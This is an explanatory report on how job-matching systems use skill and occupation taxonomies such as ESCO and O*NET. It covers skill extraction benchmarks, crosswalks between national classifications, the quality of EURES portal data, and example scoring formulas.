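ESCO has near-duplicate entries, such as "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning", so several entries often suit a sentence equally well. Decorte and colleagues had their experts group these equally suitable entries, and a program gets full credit for choosing any entry in the group. The 56 test adverts had 4,514 labels in 1,898 groups, or about 2.4 labels per group.

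That ratio gives a rough idea of how much the older scores understate accuracy. If a test accepts only one entry, a program that always finds the right group but picks an entry from it at random could score as little as 42% without making a real mistake. The actual effect must be smaller, because annotators and programs both tend to choose the most obvious entry, and some groups include entries that may not mean the same thing. One group puts "ML (computer programming)" with machine learning, although ESCO uses that form of name for programming languages and there is a language called ML. Still, a top-1 accuracy of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the suggestions were useless.

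The same near-duplicates affect real applicants. ESCO has one entry for "use CAD software" and another for "use CADD software", where the extra D stands for drafting. Suppose a vacancy has the CADD code. An engineer who writes "CADD" on a CV gets the same code, while an equally experienced engineer who writes "CAD" gets the other one. If the program counts only identical codes, the second engineer appears to lack the skill. A reviewer would notice no error, since both codes are right.

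Near-duplicates can also count one skill several times. At the best threshold, about 27% of ConTeXT-match's correct labels were redundant. Decorte and colleagues cut this to about 13% by adding a filter that keeps a skill only if it is the best fit for at least one word in the sentence. The filter helps remove duplicates within a single document, but it could make the engineers' problem worse. If it keeps "machine learning" for a CV and "utilise machine learning" for a vacancy, the two documents no longer share a code, though they might have shared both without the filter. Grouping equivalent entries once for the whole of ESCO and comparing the groups would be safer.

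### Newer tests and current language models

Veys and colleagues ran a contest in 2026 that gave partial credit. Systems had to rank 13,891 ESCO skills for sentences from English adverts and for unusual names of skills. A language model graded the top 2,000 candidates for each by answering up to four yes-or-no questions in order: whether the skill belongs to the same field, whether the text mentions or implies the activity, whether the skill is neither too general nor too minor, and whether it means the same as one a person had already chosen. For a sentence that people had labelled "use CADD software", the grades were as follows:

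| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same as a skill that people had chosen | use CAD software |
| 3 | Correct and adds something | design engineering components |
| 2 | True but too general or too minor | use ICT systems |
| 1 | Right field, but not in the text | test materials |
| 0 | Unrelated field | design hair style |

A human expert graded 280 examples without seeing the model's grades. The expert's grade matched the model's for 59% of them and was within one grade for 90%, treating grades 3 and 4 as the same. When the two differed, the model's grade was usually more generous.

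The contest scored the first 100 skills in each ranking with a measure called nDCG. Each skill earns 2^grade − 1 points, divided by log₂ (position + 1), so a skill counts for less the lower it is ranked. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. If only two skills are relevant, with grades 4 and 3, a system that puts them first and second but in the wrong order scores 0.85.

The winning system scored 0.846, CurriculumMatch 0.629 and a keyword search 0.225, though these scores are not percentages of correct skills. On the advert sentences, an average of 9 of the winner's first 100 skills were unrelated to the text, compared with 34 to 37 for the two small trained models and 79 for the keyword search. One contestant's system made errors such as matching a software "cut-over" to the skill "operate cutting equipment".

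The older scoring method, which credits only the skills that people had labelled, would have ranked the winner 12th. Treating every unlabelled skill as wrong can also make training worse. The winning team found that 60% to 72% of the unlabelled skills it had sampled as wrong answers deserved some credit, and training on those labels lowered one model's score by 0.076.

Current language models do well on this task. One team searched for candidates with an embedding model and had Claude reorder the top 200. The team scored 0.811 and came 11th in the contest without training any model. After the contest, Veys and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the contestants' materials and let it build a system unattended. It scored 0.786 and 0.777 on two of the five datasets, where the winner scored about 0.84, but ran out of memory before finishing the rest.

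The gain is expensive because it relies on much larger models. The smallest contest system whose size Veys and colleagues could determine had 42 times as many parameters as CurriculumMatch. Older language models were also expensive to run. In a test by Decorte and colleagues, ConTeXT-match processed 136 sentences in 19 seconds for about $0.0005, while a system using GPT-4 took nearly 15 minutes and cost about $4. A sensible compromise would be to find candidate skills with a small model and use a language model only for the doubtful ones.

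There are reasons to be careful with the contest results. A language model set the grades, so a ranking system built on similar models may score well partly because it makes the same judgements. The organisers also removed 61 of 218 entries because their rankings followed the publicly available answers too closely. The contest was only in English. In tests by De Lange and colleagues covering 28 languages, neither of the two multilingual models had a mean average precision above 0.17 for skill extraction.

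### O*NET's broader skills

Some ESCO skills are so general that a program can assign them correctly without reading the text. Veys and colleagues found that skills such as "work in a team" were correct for 10% to 36% of the advert sentences. One team raised its score by 0.023 just by favouring skills that were often correct.

All 35 of O*NET's skills are about this general. "Onboarding" would probably come under "Instructing", and the closest skill for "payroll" may be "Mathematics". With only 35 skills to choose from and little overlap between them, a program should make fewer mistakes. The two engineers would get the same skill whichever abbreviation they used, but the payroll specialist would also share "Mathematics" with a surveyor and a physics teacher. Finding one of these skills in a CV also adds little to the ratings that come with the occupation code.

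O*NET describes jobs in detail through its tasks, and matching text to these tasks is about as hard as matching it to ESCO skills. Meisenbacher and colleagues also built a tool for this, with an estimated precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.56. For a barista vacancy, it correctly found serving hot drinks and restocking shelves. It also returned "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" and "Determine packaging requirements", neither of which is part of the job.

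## Converting codes between national systems, ESCO and O*NET

A CV and a vacancy can both have the right code and still not be directly comparable if the codes come from different lists. The people partner's CV might have a code from Sweden's national classification, while the vacancy has O*NET's 13-1071.00. The program then needs a crosswalk to compare them. Many entries have no exact counterpart, so the crosswalk's makers also record how well each pair fits.

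### Exact, broader, narrower and close matches

Countries that map their own lists to ESCO use four relations. The European Commission's *EURES countries adoption/mapping to ESCO* (2025) illustrates them with German-language skills, apparently from Austria's national list:

| Relation of the national entry to ESCO's | National entry | ESCO entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | frustration tolerance | deal with frustration |
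| More specific than | expert advice | consultation |
| More general than | wig production | colour wigs, repair wigs |
| Close match | creativity | think creatively, develop creative ideas |

With an exact match, a program can swap one code for the other without losing information. If it replaces "expert advice" with the broader "consultation", the result is true but vaguer. Replacing "wig production" with the narrower "colour wigs" and "repair wigs" is riskier, because a wigmaker may never have repaired wigs. In a close match, the two entries overlap heavily, but neither clearly contains the other.

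Narrower matches can cause serious errors if a program ignores the relation and simply replaces one code with the other. In another of the Commission's examples, "quality awareness" is correctly listed as more general than ESCO's "footwear quality". Replacing the first with the second would credit a laboratory assistant who has quality awareness with knowledge of footwear.

People can also disagree about which relation applies. The Commission treats "cleanliness" as an exact match for "pay attention to hygiene", though a cook can keep a clean kitchen and still store raw chicken above the salad. It calls "intercultural competence" more specific than "show intercultural awareness", but many people would say that awareness is one part of the competence. If the examples chosen to teach the method are debatable, a table with thousands of rows will contain many debatable choices.

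### What two conversions in a row can lose

Crosswalks usually go through a shared list to save work. If 31 countries each had their own classification, linking every pair directly would take 465 tables (31 × 30 ÷ 2), while linking each one to ESCO would take 31. But a comparison between two countries then depends on two mappings, and their errors can combine.

Suppose an Austrian adviser has the skill "expert advice", which becomes "consultation" in ESCO. If a second country's list has an entry for "legal consultation", which is more specific than ESCO's, a program that follows the links turns the adviser into someone who gives legal advice. Both links are correct, but together they give a false result. What a program can safely conclude depends on the order of the relations:

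| ESCO's entry, compared with the first list's | Second list's entry, compared with ESCO's | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both entries mean the same |
| Broader | Broader | The result is true but vague |
| Broader | Narrower | The two entries may have nothing in common |
| Narrower | Broader | The two entries overlap, perhaps only slightly |
| Narrower | Narrower | The result adds details that may be false |
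| Close | Close | Nothing is certain |

*SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009) is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for linking entries in different classifications. It defines a close match as a link between entries similar enough to replace each other in some searches, a definition reproduced in *skos:closeMatch* by Statens vegvesen, the Norwegian road authority. If A is a close match for B, and B for C, the standard deliberately does not let software infer that A is a close match for C, because of the risk of "compound errors".

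Each added conversion is another chance for error. In *The boring part first*, an August 2026 blog post, the data analyst Giles linked O*NET to ANZSCO, an Australian and New Zealand classification. No official table existed, so Giles went through ESCO, ISCO-08 and then OSCA, Australia's newer classification. The Australian table uses ISCO-08's four-digit groups, so Giles had to discard ESCO's finer occupations. A human resources officer would be left with only group 2423, which also covers careers advisers.

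Several entries also had more than one counterpart at each step. O*NET's legislators, for example, belong to more than one European category. Giles kept a link only if it held for at least half of the detailed occupations in an ANZSCO group. Most O*NET occupations remained, but Giles warns that some categories probably lost more than others and that some occupations were put in the wrong group. A code with no counterpart disappears without an error message. Giles concluded that comparing titles or descriptions directly, as the European Commission did to link O*NET to ESCO, would be easier to justify.

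### The official crosswalk between ESCO and O*NET

The European Commission and the US Department of Labor made the official crosswalk between mid-2021 and mid-2022. Comparing each of O*NET's 1,016 occupations with each of ESCO's roughly 3,000 would have meant judging about three million pairs. A language model reduced this to about 10,000 by suggesting ten ESCO occupations for every O*NET occupation.

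The model was a version of BERT, an early language model, that the Commission had trained further on experts' feedback, national classifications, qualifications and online vacancies. It ranked the ESCO occupations by comparing embeddings of the titles and descriptions in both databases. The work then went through these stages:

1. A member of the ESCO team judged the relation between each suggested pair, using written rules and details such as job titles, descriptions and tasks.
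2. A second person checked the decision, and a third joined if the first two disagreed.
3. Staff at the Department of Labor, who knew O*NET better, reviewed the results.
4. The two teams discussed any remaining disagreements.

The Commission divided the O*NET occupations into three batches, each with a similar mix of occupational groups. After each batch, it compared several models with the human decisions and used the best one to make suggestions for the next batch. The third model ranked 85% of the exact matches first among its suggestions. The figure was 90% when the Commission also counted broad, narrow and close matches.

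The 85% figure measures how well the model ranked the pairs that people later accepted. It does not measure the accuracy of the crosswalk, because people made the final decisions. It may also overstate the model's performance. If the validators considered only the ten suggestions, an exact match that the model had ranked eleventh would not have been counted.

The Commission's account of the method doesn't include the number of matches of each type in the published table. But O*NET has only about a third as many occupations as ESCO, so if each one is an exact match for at most one ESCO occupation, no more than about a third of ESCO's occupations can have an exact match. The real share is probably lower, since the two lists also divide up work differently. Readers can find it by counting the exact matches in the table, which the Commission offers as a free download.

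The table comes in two versions. The smaller one has exact, broad, narrow and close matches. The larger one adds "related" matches, which neither the second check nor the American review covered. The Commission describes these as lower-quality data and publishes them mainly to help developers train and test models. A developer who picks the larger file because it looks more complete will get links that may have been judged by only one person.

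Every ESCO occupation has at least one O*NET counterpart, but some O*NET occupations may not match any ESCO occupation. Giles counted 958 O*NET occupations in a crosswalk, 58 fewer than O*NET-SOC contains. The validators finished almost two years before ESCO added 35 occupations in May 2024, so a service that uses the newer ESCO should check whether its copy of the table includes them.

Developers often use the crosswalk to attach O*NET's ratings to jobs coded in another system. When one occupation corresponds to two in O*NET, they usually average the ratings. If negotiation scores 80 in one and 20 in the other, the average is 50, which describes neither job. The UK government's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document* found that some occupations in the 2010 British classification had no O*NET match and that others relied heavily on averaging.

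### How closely Sweden's list fits ESCO

Sweden has put a lot of work into mapping its occupations and skills to ESCO, but JobTech Development's *Mapping ESCO Skills and Occupations* (2024) reports that 22% of the occupations match exactly. Most of the others, and most skills, have only a broad match, which normally means that the nearest ESCO entry covers more than the Swedish one.

Petter Nygård, an occupational analyst at the Swedish employment service, attributes the poor fit between the Swedish system and ESCO to differences in detail, in the qualifications that occupations require and in which industries are common. The size of the lists does not explain it. Sweden has about 3,600 occupations, slightly more than ESCO, but its 6,400 skills are fewer than half of ESCO's total, so one would expect ESCO's skills to be narrower. The level of detail also varies within ESCO, so it can be finer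 than the Swedish list in one field and coarser in another.

Nygård thinks a closer review of similar occupations could raise the 22%, though with considerable effort. The employment service prefers to do the mapping itself and has mapped every version of ESCO to its current classification. It keeps ESCO's entries in its own database as separate concepts, so staff can change a link without changing either list.

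Exact matches are rarer when comparing jobs between two countries, because both countries' codes have to be converted to ESCO. If a second country also had exact matches for 22% of its occupations, and common and rare occupations were equally likely to match, only about 5% of comparisons (0.22 × 0.22) would have an exact match on both sides. The real share could be higher, because common occupations such as nurse or bricklayer are probably easier to match. If one of the countries has adopted ESCO, only the other country's codes need converting.

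### The legal duty to convert

Article 19 of the EURES Regulation, a 2016 EU law, requires member states to adopt ESCO or map their national classifications to it. They must then use the mapping tables to convert the codes automatically before sending vacancies and CVs to the EURES portal. According to the European Commission, ESCO codes must either replace the national codes or appear beside them in every record.

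Keeping both codes is better because the service can convert the original code again if someone later corrects the table. If the service has deleted the original, it cannot recover the difference between "expert advice" and "consultation".

The Commission advises countries to adopt ESCO if their own classification is out of date, is expensive to maintain or lacks a list of skills. It advises countries with a widely used classification and a lot of historical data to map it to ESCO instead. Portugal's employment service adopted ESCO. It had matched people to jobs with the national classification and had no skills database beyond 32 general skills. Staff can no longer select the old occupations, but the service keeps a mapping from them to ESCO so that its statistics remain comparable. It expected vacancy descriptions to improve within months and jobseekers' existing profiles to improve only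 gradually.

By March 2025, 24 countries had finished mapping their occupations to ESCO and five had adopted ESCO's. Only seven had finished mapping their skills and six had adopted ESCO's, so at most 13 of the 31 EURES countries were ready to send skills in ESCO's terms. The European Commission's *EURES state of play* (2024) reported that a year earlier six countries had mapped their skills and five had adopted ESCO's.

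### What arrived at the EURES portal

A finished mapping table has no effect unless a country's software applies it. The European Commission's *EURES state of play* (2025) contains a check of the 1,151,584 CVs on the portal on 25 February 2025. These are the overall results and some of the larger or more revealing sources:

| Source | CVs | Desired job has any occupation code | Desired job has an ESCO code | Skill codes sent | Skill codes valid |
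|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,151,584 | 87% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 475,943 | 96% | 5% | 89% | 75% |
| Greece | 265,353 | 100% | 99% | 31% | 31% |
| Europass | 137,736 | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Slovakia | 28,237 | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ireland | 4,314 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Germany | 4,182 | 100% | 91% | 97% | 97% |

The gap between 87% and 40% is made up of CVs that have only an ISCO-08 code. On average, one ISCO-08 group contains about seven ESCO occupations. For example, if a French human resources officer and a French careers adviser both have only the code 2423 on their CVs, the code doesn't distinguish them. For jobs that people had already held, only 54% of CVs had any code, and only 22% had an ESCO code.

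France and Greece supplied nearly two-thirds of the CVs, so a change in French software can move the European average more than a reform in twenty smaller countries. France also accounts for nearly all of the drop in skill codes from 50% to 44%, or about 69,000 CVs. Ireland's result is more dramatic, but it affects only 4,314 people.

Ireland sent skill codes for every CV, and none passed. Yet the Commission's June 2025 presentation cites the country's JobsIreland site as a good example of adopting ESCO. The site automatically compares employers' needs with candidates' profiles, and the Commission credits ESCO with making the matches more accurate. The Commission's tables don't give a cause for the failure, but if the codes work on the Irish site, the fault is probably in how the Irish system exports them or how EURES reads them. Old identifiers or a wrong format could make every code fail.

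Other countries had a conversion table but did not use it. Slovakia had mapped both its occupations and its skills by March 2024, but a year later its CVs had neither occupation nor skill codes from ESCO. Luxembourg, Iceland and Slovenia had also mapped or adopted ESCO's skills, but they sent no skill codes either, even though all 302 of Slovenia's CVs had valid ones in early 2024. For 16 of the 28 countries with CVs on the portal, the share of CVs with skill codes rounded to 0%.

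The Europass figures are hard to interpret because the table records no skill codes sent, but at least one code error in 61% of the CVs. The portal may count only the codes it can read. Europass profiles should improve, since the Commission has made ESCO skills compulsory for anyone who publishes one on EURES.

The validation checks appear to test whether a code is technically valid, not whether it suits the person, so a "footwear quality" code assigned to a laboratory assistant would pass. Of Sweden's 2,123 CVs, 96% had ESCO codes for the desired job, and all of those codes passed, though only 22% of Swedish occupations match ESCO exactly.

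The Commission's target for CVs is also low. It expects that every vacancy will have a code for the job on offer, but only that more than 0% of CVs will have a code for the desired job or for skills. A country could therefore meet the CV target with one coded CV. Some leeway makes sense, because a jobseeker may not name a desired job.

### Vacancies, and the change since 2024

For vacancies, the 2025 check includes the occupations in which employers want experience. Only 14% of 2,242,826 vacancies had a code for one. Germany and France, which together supplied 71% of the vacancies, sent no such codes. Lithuania had the same problem with occupations as Ireland had with skills. An ESCO code for required experience appeared in 79% of Lithuania's vacancies, but none passed the check.

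These vacancies can still have an occupation code when experience codes are missing, because the code for the job on offer is a separate field. In early 2024, 84% of Germany's vacancies and 78% of France's had at least one valid ESCO occupation code. The share for all vacancies was 57%, calculated by adding up the European Commission's country figures for that date. Only 15% of all vacancies had a valid ESCO skill, and nearly nine in ten of those came from Germany.

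The same sums for CVs allow a rough comparison over a year. The share with a valid ESCO occupation code was about 39% in early 2024 and 40% in February 2025. The share with a valid skill code rose from about 31% to 44%, and almost all of that rise came from France and the Flemish employment service. The two checks may define the occupation field differently, so the comparison is more reliable for skills.

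Some progress is therefore possible within a year if a large employment service fixes its software. The Commission has tried to encourage this with training, technical help, reports that list each country's errors, and letters sent to all 27 member states in April 2024. In June 2025 it described a check in which a language model suggests ESCO occupations for each national entry and staff review the cases where its suggestions differ from the existing table. Sweden volunteered to test it. The check can find careless links with little staff time, but it will miss any mistake that both the model and the original mappers made, and it cannot help a country that doesn't apply its table.

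### How much the conversion errors matter

The European Commission says that incorrect transcoding makes automated matching less effective. In 2024, it told countries that the way they map their lists heavily influences match scores. Mapping errors can affect these scores because ESCO codes feed four of the nine criteria that the EURES matching engine uses. The Commission has not published a count of the matches lost to wrong or missing codes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

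It may not be very large at present, because few people use the portal's CVs. According to the European Commission's *EURES activity 2022-2024* (2025), EURES staff reviewed only about 3% of them in 2024. The report calls for an investigation into how staff match people to jobs if they don't use the portal. Poor codes could be part of the reason, because advisers have little reason to return to a search that gives bad results, but the report does not test this. It does confirm that nearly all member states have mapping tables, and that vacancies and CVs still reach the portal without being converted.

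Despite these problems, the European Commission told national officials in March 2025 that ESCO would play a key role in two plans, one to make skills and qualifications easier to use across borders and one to recruit workers from outside the EU. Before the skills and qualifications plan came out, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) argued that the EU needed no new tools beyond ESCO, Europass and the European Qualifications Framework, which compares levels of education.

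The Commission adopted its Fair Labour Mobility package on 15 September 2026, including the "Skills Portability Act", a proposed regulation on digital and comparable qualifications. EUbusiness' *EU pushes simpler rules, effective enforcement for fair labour mobility* (2026) describes plans to put digital qualifications in the EU Digital Identity Wallet within three years of adoption, but does not mention ESCO. A digital diploma could prove that a nurse has qualified, and a matching program might use it to check the nurse's occupation code. It would be much less useful for checking the code of an experienced human resources officer, whose job may not require a particular diploma, so the code on the officer's CV would still depend on the conversion table.

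## How codes and skills become a match score

Once a CV and a vacancy have codes from the same list, a matching program scores how well they match and ranks people or jobs by that score. There is no standard formula, and the developer's choice affects how much a wrong code or missing skill lowers someone's ranking.

### Comparing occupation codes

The simplest programs look for identical occupation codes. Others give partial credit for neighbouring codes, for example by counting the leading digits that two ISCO-08 codes share:

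code score = shared leading digits ÷ 4

A human resources officer (2423) and a staff trainer (2424) share their first three digits and score 0.75. The officer and a human resources manager (1212) share no leading digits and score 0, although one job often leads to the other. A dancer (2653) scores 0.25 against the officer's job, higher than the manager, because ISCO-08 classes both dancers and human resources officers as professionals.

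People can identify related occupations better than a comparison of code digits can. In Competent, the occupational database used by the Flemish employment service VDAB, each occupation record names related occupations that a person could move into, with or without extra training, according to VDAB's *Working with Competent* (2022). A program that used these links could connect the officer with the manager, as long as somebody had recorded the link.

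### Counting skills

Code scores can't separate two people with the same code, but skills can:

skill score = essential skills the person has ÷ essential skills the job needs

Suppose a human resources vacancy has ten essential skills, taken from the advert or from ESCO's record for the occupation, and the people partner's CV shows seven of them. The score is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. *A Novel Approach for Learning How to Automatically Match Job Offers* (2016) describes counting requirements like this as the existing practice at the time. The score is easy to explain to an applicant because the program can name the three missing skills.

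Errors in the skill list directly affect the score. If the program fails to recognise "onboarding" as one of the seven matched skills, the score falls to 0.60. If the ten skills include both "employment law" and "labour legislation", and the people partner has credit only for the first, merging the two in ESCO would raise the score to 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, with no change to the CV.

The skill score ignores everything else on the CV. Some programs use Jaccard similarity instead, which takes both lists into account:

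Jaccard similarity = skills in both documents ÷ different skills in either document

If a CV shows 12 skills and 7 of them match the vacancy's 10, the two documents contain 15 different skills, and the similarity is 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47. If the applicant adds five skills from an earlier career that are not in the vacancy, the similarity drops to 7 ÷ 20, or 0.35. That makes sense for finding similar documents, but it is strange to give applicants a lower score for having more skills.

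### Giving credit for related skills

Neither count gives credit for a skill that is related but not the same. *JobMatchAI* (Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) describes a job-search platform that links candidates, jobs and skills in a graph, a network of connected entries. Its links between related skills come from ESCO version 1.1.1 and a table the researchers made by hand for terms ESCO lacks, such as new machine learning tools. The program follows up to two links from each skill, so a candidate who lists Kubernetes, a program for running software across many computers, can match a job that asks for "container orchestration", the general name for that work.

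JobMatchAI adds a bonus for related skills to the Jaccard similarity. A simpler, invented formula shows the idea. Each required skill earns 1 point if the person has it, 0.5 if a skill on the CV is one link away, and 0.25 if the nearest is two links away:

graph score = total points ÷ number of required skills

If the people partner has seven of the ten skills, is one link away from an eighth and two links away from a ninth, the score is 7.75 ÷ 10, or about 0.78.

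The accuracy of the score depends on the links between skills. If a developer took those links from the Commission's co-occurrence scores, anyone who listed "office software" could get half a point for "bookkeeping regulations". Researchers also had no standard test of whether a program judges related skills correctly until *SKILLMATCH* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2024) introduced one built from millions of job adverts.

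### Combining the scores

Most services also care about things like location and pay. JobMatchAI gives each factor a score from 0 to 1 and adds them up with these weights, which users can change:

total = 0.35 × skills + 0.25 × experience + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × salary + 0.10 × text similarity + 0.05 × company preferences

If an extraction error lowers the skill score by 0.10, the total falls by 0.035. That hardly matters when five people apply, but it could move someone down many places in a list of hundreds.

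A program can also learn the weights from past outcomes, such as which candidates employers interviewed. A basic version, logistic regression, works like this:

z = a + b × (same occupation code) + c × (skill score)

probability of an interview = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The first input is 1 if the codes match and 0 if they don't. Suppose training sets a to −3, b to 2 and c to 3. With the right code and a skill score of 0.70, the people partner has z = 1.1 and a probability of 0.75. If the program misses one skill, the probability falls to 0.69. If it instead assigns the wrong occupation code, the probability falls to 0.29.

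Training on past data can make up for some of a taxonomy's faults. If the codes were often wrong, they would predict interviews poorly, so training would give them a small weight. But that weight would also be small for people whose codes are right. Past data can also hide a fault. If a service never showed people partners to employers with human resources vacancies, its records contain no people partners who got an interview for those jobs.

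### Comparing O*NET profiles

Because O*NET rates every occupation on the same descriptors, a program can treat each occupation as a list of numbers and measure how far apart two lists are. A common measure is Euclidean distance:

distance (a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Suppose a jobseeker scores 2 on reading comprehension and 3 on time management. An occupation rated 2 and 4 is at a distance of 1, and an occupation rated 5 and 7 is at a distance of 5, so the program recommends the first. The measure treats too much skill the same as too little, so someone who scored 5 and 7 would also be at a distance of 5 from a job rated 2 and 3.

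Alonso, Dessí and colleagues (2025), in *A novel approach for job matching and skill recommendation using transformers*, built a system that compares a CV's phrases and sentences with seven groups of O*NET entries, including skills, tasks and software. If the similarity exceeds 0.65, the program adds O*NET's rating of that entry to the occupation's score. For each group, it calculates:

group score = matched ratings ÷ highest possible ratings + 0.5 × matched ratings

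The total is the sum of the seven group scores. The researchers added the second term because occupations with long lists of tools and tasks, such as IT jobs, were scoring too low. But this term outweighs the first. Suppose one occupation has 25 tasks, all rated 4, and a CV matches six of them. Its group score is 24 ÷ 100 + 12, or 12.24. Another occupation has ten tasks, all rated 4, and the CV matches five, so its group score is 20 ÷ 40 + 10, or 10.50. The first occupation scores higher, although the CV matches only 24% of its tasks and 50% of the second's.

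The cut-off can also exclude obvious matches. In the researchers' example, the closest O*NET entry to the word "Computers" in a CV was "Computers and Electronics". Their similarity was 0.639, just below the 0.65 cut-off, so the aspiring Java programmer got no credit for computer knowledge. The researchers also describe the ratings of abilities, knowledge, skills and activities as importance scores, but they give a rating of 6.83 for mathematicians' knowledge of mathematics. O*NET's importance scale stops at 5, so that figure must be a level rating. The mix-up may not change many rankings, since important skills usually have high levels too.

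### Skills credited from a past job

When a CV lists job titles and little else, a program can fill the gap with inferred skills, as the European Commission suggests. Suppose three people apply for the vacancy with ten essential skills:

- An officer with eight years' experience wrote only "HR officer" and the dates.
- The people partner described the work in enough detail to show seven of the skills.
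- A trainee has been an HR officer for three months and wrote only the title.

From the text alone, their skill scores are 0, 0.70 and 0. If the program credits each with all the essential skills of a human resources officer, and the vacancy's skills come from the same ESCO record, all three score 1.00. This gives the experienced officer a fair chance, but it also credits the trainee with skills that take years to learn, and the people partner's detailed CV no longer helps. The skill score also no longer adds any information, because it is 1.00 whenever the occupation codes match.

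A program could count inferred skills at half value. The experienced officer and the trainee would then each score 0.50, and the people partner would score 0.85. To separate the officer from the trainee, the program would need to use their years of experience.

VDAB's guide states that Competent's records describe experienced professionals, not school leavers or newcomers, and that a record's "basic activities" are those most people in the occupation share, not necessarily the most important ones. A program can therefore infer them fairly safely for someone with experience. The record separately lists "specific activities" that only some workers do, and a program should not infer these from a job title.

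Inferred skills can also mislead when a person moves to another country. VDAB's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024*, describes a woman who qualified as a nurse in Angola but had to retrain as a care assistant and improve her Dutch to work in care in Flanders. A program that inferred her skills from the word "nurse" would credit her with nursing skills, which she may well have, and send her vacancies she could not take.

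This method doesn't help people who learned a skill outside paid work. Someone who ran a charity's payroll as a volunteer has no job title from which the system can infer that skill, so they fall behind as other applicants' scores rise.

Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, tested inferred skills against measured ones in a randomised trial. Between September 2022 and June 2023, they recruited 1,264 unemployed people in the Swiss canton of Zurich. All of them took an online test of twelve O*NET descriptors, such as reading comprehension, stress tolerance and inductive reasoning. The researchers then randomly gave them one of three versions of a job-search site. One had no recommendations. Another recommended the ten occupations closest to the person's previous job, using this distance:

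distance = (distance on the twelve descriptors + average distance on nine other groups of O*NET descriptors) ÷ 2

The third version used the same formula but replaced the previous job's ratings on the twelve descriptors with the person's own test scores. The other half of the formula still used the previous job, so the trial compared partly measured skills with skills inferred entirely from that job.

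The researchers counted months without work over the next eight months. They also split people by experience in their last job and by how well their test scores fitted its O*NET ratings:

| Group | People | Average months without work, no recommendations | Change with past-job recommendations | Change with tested-skill recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,264 | 5.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
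| Poor fit, under four years' experience | 112 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Good fit, under four years | 78 | 5.3 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Good fit, four years or more | 525 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Poor fit, four years or more | 549 | 5.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Only the reduction of 1.4 months remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several groups, and their standard was lenient, allowing for a fifth of such findings to be false. The group was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of 2.8 months. But the result is plausible, because a program that infers skills from a person's year in an unsuitable job recommends more unsuitable jobs.

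The trial found no clear difference between inferring skills and testing them for people with at least four years' experience, who made up 85% of the sample. It may have understated any effect because about half of the participants never clicked on a vacancy on the site. Testing also took effort, and only about 14% of the people invited joined the study, which required completing the questionnaire and the test.

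### What employment services and companies use

VDAB has matched people with jobs automatically through Competent since early 2013, according to Cedefop. VDAB's guide for partner organisations describes two levels of matching. Each vacancy has exactly one occupation template, which links it to people who want that kind of work. Employers can then add individual competences, which allow a finer match. In the guide's example, a vacancy for a secondary school teacher also has a code for preparing lessons.

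Competent has its own list of skills. According to VDAB's guide, Flemish experts adapted it to their labour market from ROME, the French employment service's database. The OECD says it also builds on ESCO. All of Belgium's public employment services agreed to use it in 2015, and the Dutch service has used an adapted version since January 2021. Verachtert and De Keersmaecker (2023), in *Inspiring skills matching policy*, report that it has about 600 occupations, 4,000 skills and 4,000 areas of knowledge, and is updated four times a year. It has a fifth as many occupations as ESCO, but a new job title can be added within months. The drawback, they note, is that a good list has to be stable as well as up to date.

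VDAB later added Jobnet, which *Deep learning and AI for better skills matching* (Klewais) presents as job matching with deep learning. Radix, a Belgian AI company that worked with VDAB, reported in 2019 slides that Jobnet was trained on about 15 million labels, 3.5 million candidates and 4.5 million jobs. More than 3.2 million people were receiving its suggestions. The VDAB site showed jobseekers suggestions from employers and advisers, suggestions that fitted their profile, and jobs that similar jobseekers had found interesting. The last kind can help someone with a wrong code, because it depends on what people do on the site. Radix does not list Jobnet's inputs, so it is unclear how much a Competent code affects its rankings.

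VDAB also uses occupation data to decide how much help to offer jobseekers. According to the annual report, another model estimates each day how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months, using factors such as age, work experience and desired occupations. Advisers' assessments count too. At the end of 2024, VDAB had placed 57% of its unemployed jobseekers in the group furthest from work.

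The EURES portal cannot compare a CV without ESCO codes on the four matching criteria that depend on them. The European Commission says that ESCO improves matching on the JobsIreland site, even across languages, but gives no figures.

The private company TechWolf trains its published models, including the skill extraction model by Decorte and colleagues, on ESCO. Customers who use these models inherit ESCO's gaps even if they never use the database directly.

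### Comparing the texts directly

The alternative is to skip the codes and compare the CV with the vacancy. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, describe how the staffing company ManpowerGroup does this. A language model rewrites each vacancy as a short English search text and a list of keywords in the original language. The program then makes two ranked lists of candidates, one by comparing embeddings and one by searching for the keywords. It combines them with a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

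score = 1 ÷ (60 + position in the first list) + 1 ÷ (60 + position in the second list)

A candidate in tenth place on both lists scores 1/70 + 1/70, or 0.029. A candidate who is first on one list and 60th on the other scores 1/61 + 1/120, or 0.025. The method favours candidates who rank reasonably well on both lists. Separate rules exclude candidates who live too far away or are unavailable.

The company objects to taxonomies because somebody has to update them as new certificates, machines and regional job titles appear. A direct comparison can match "street lighting maintenance" with "installation of public lighting networks" without a taxonomy entry for either. It also keeps details that codes lose, such as the size of the payroll someone ran.

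Embeddings handle short, exact terms poorly. A French warehouse may need someone with "CACES R489", a forklift certificate, and an embedding may place it close to certificates the warehouse can't accept, so the company also searches for keywords. Four of the five researchers work for ManpowerGroup, and their paper compares embedding models with one another, not with a system that uses ESCO or O*NET.

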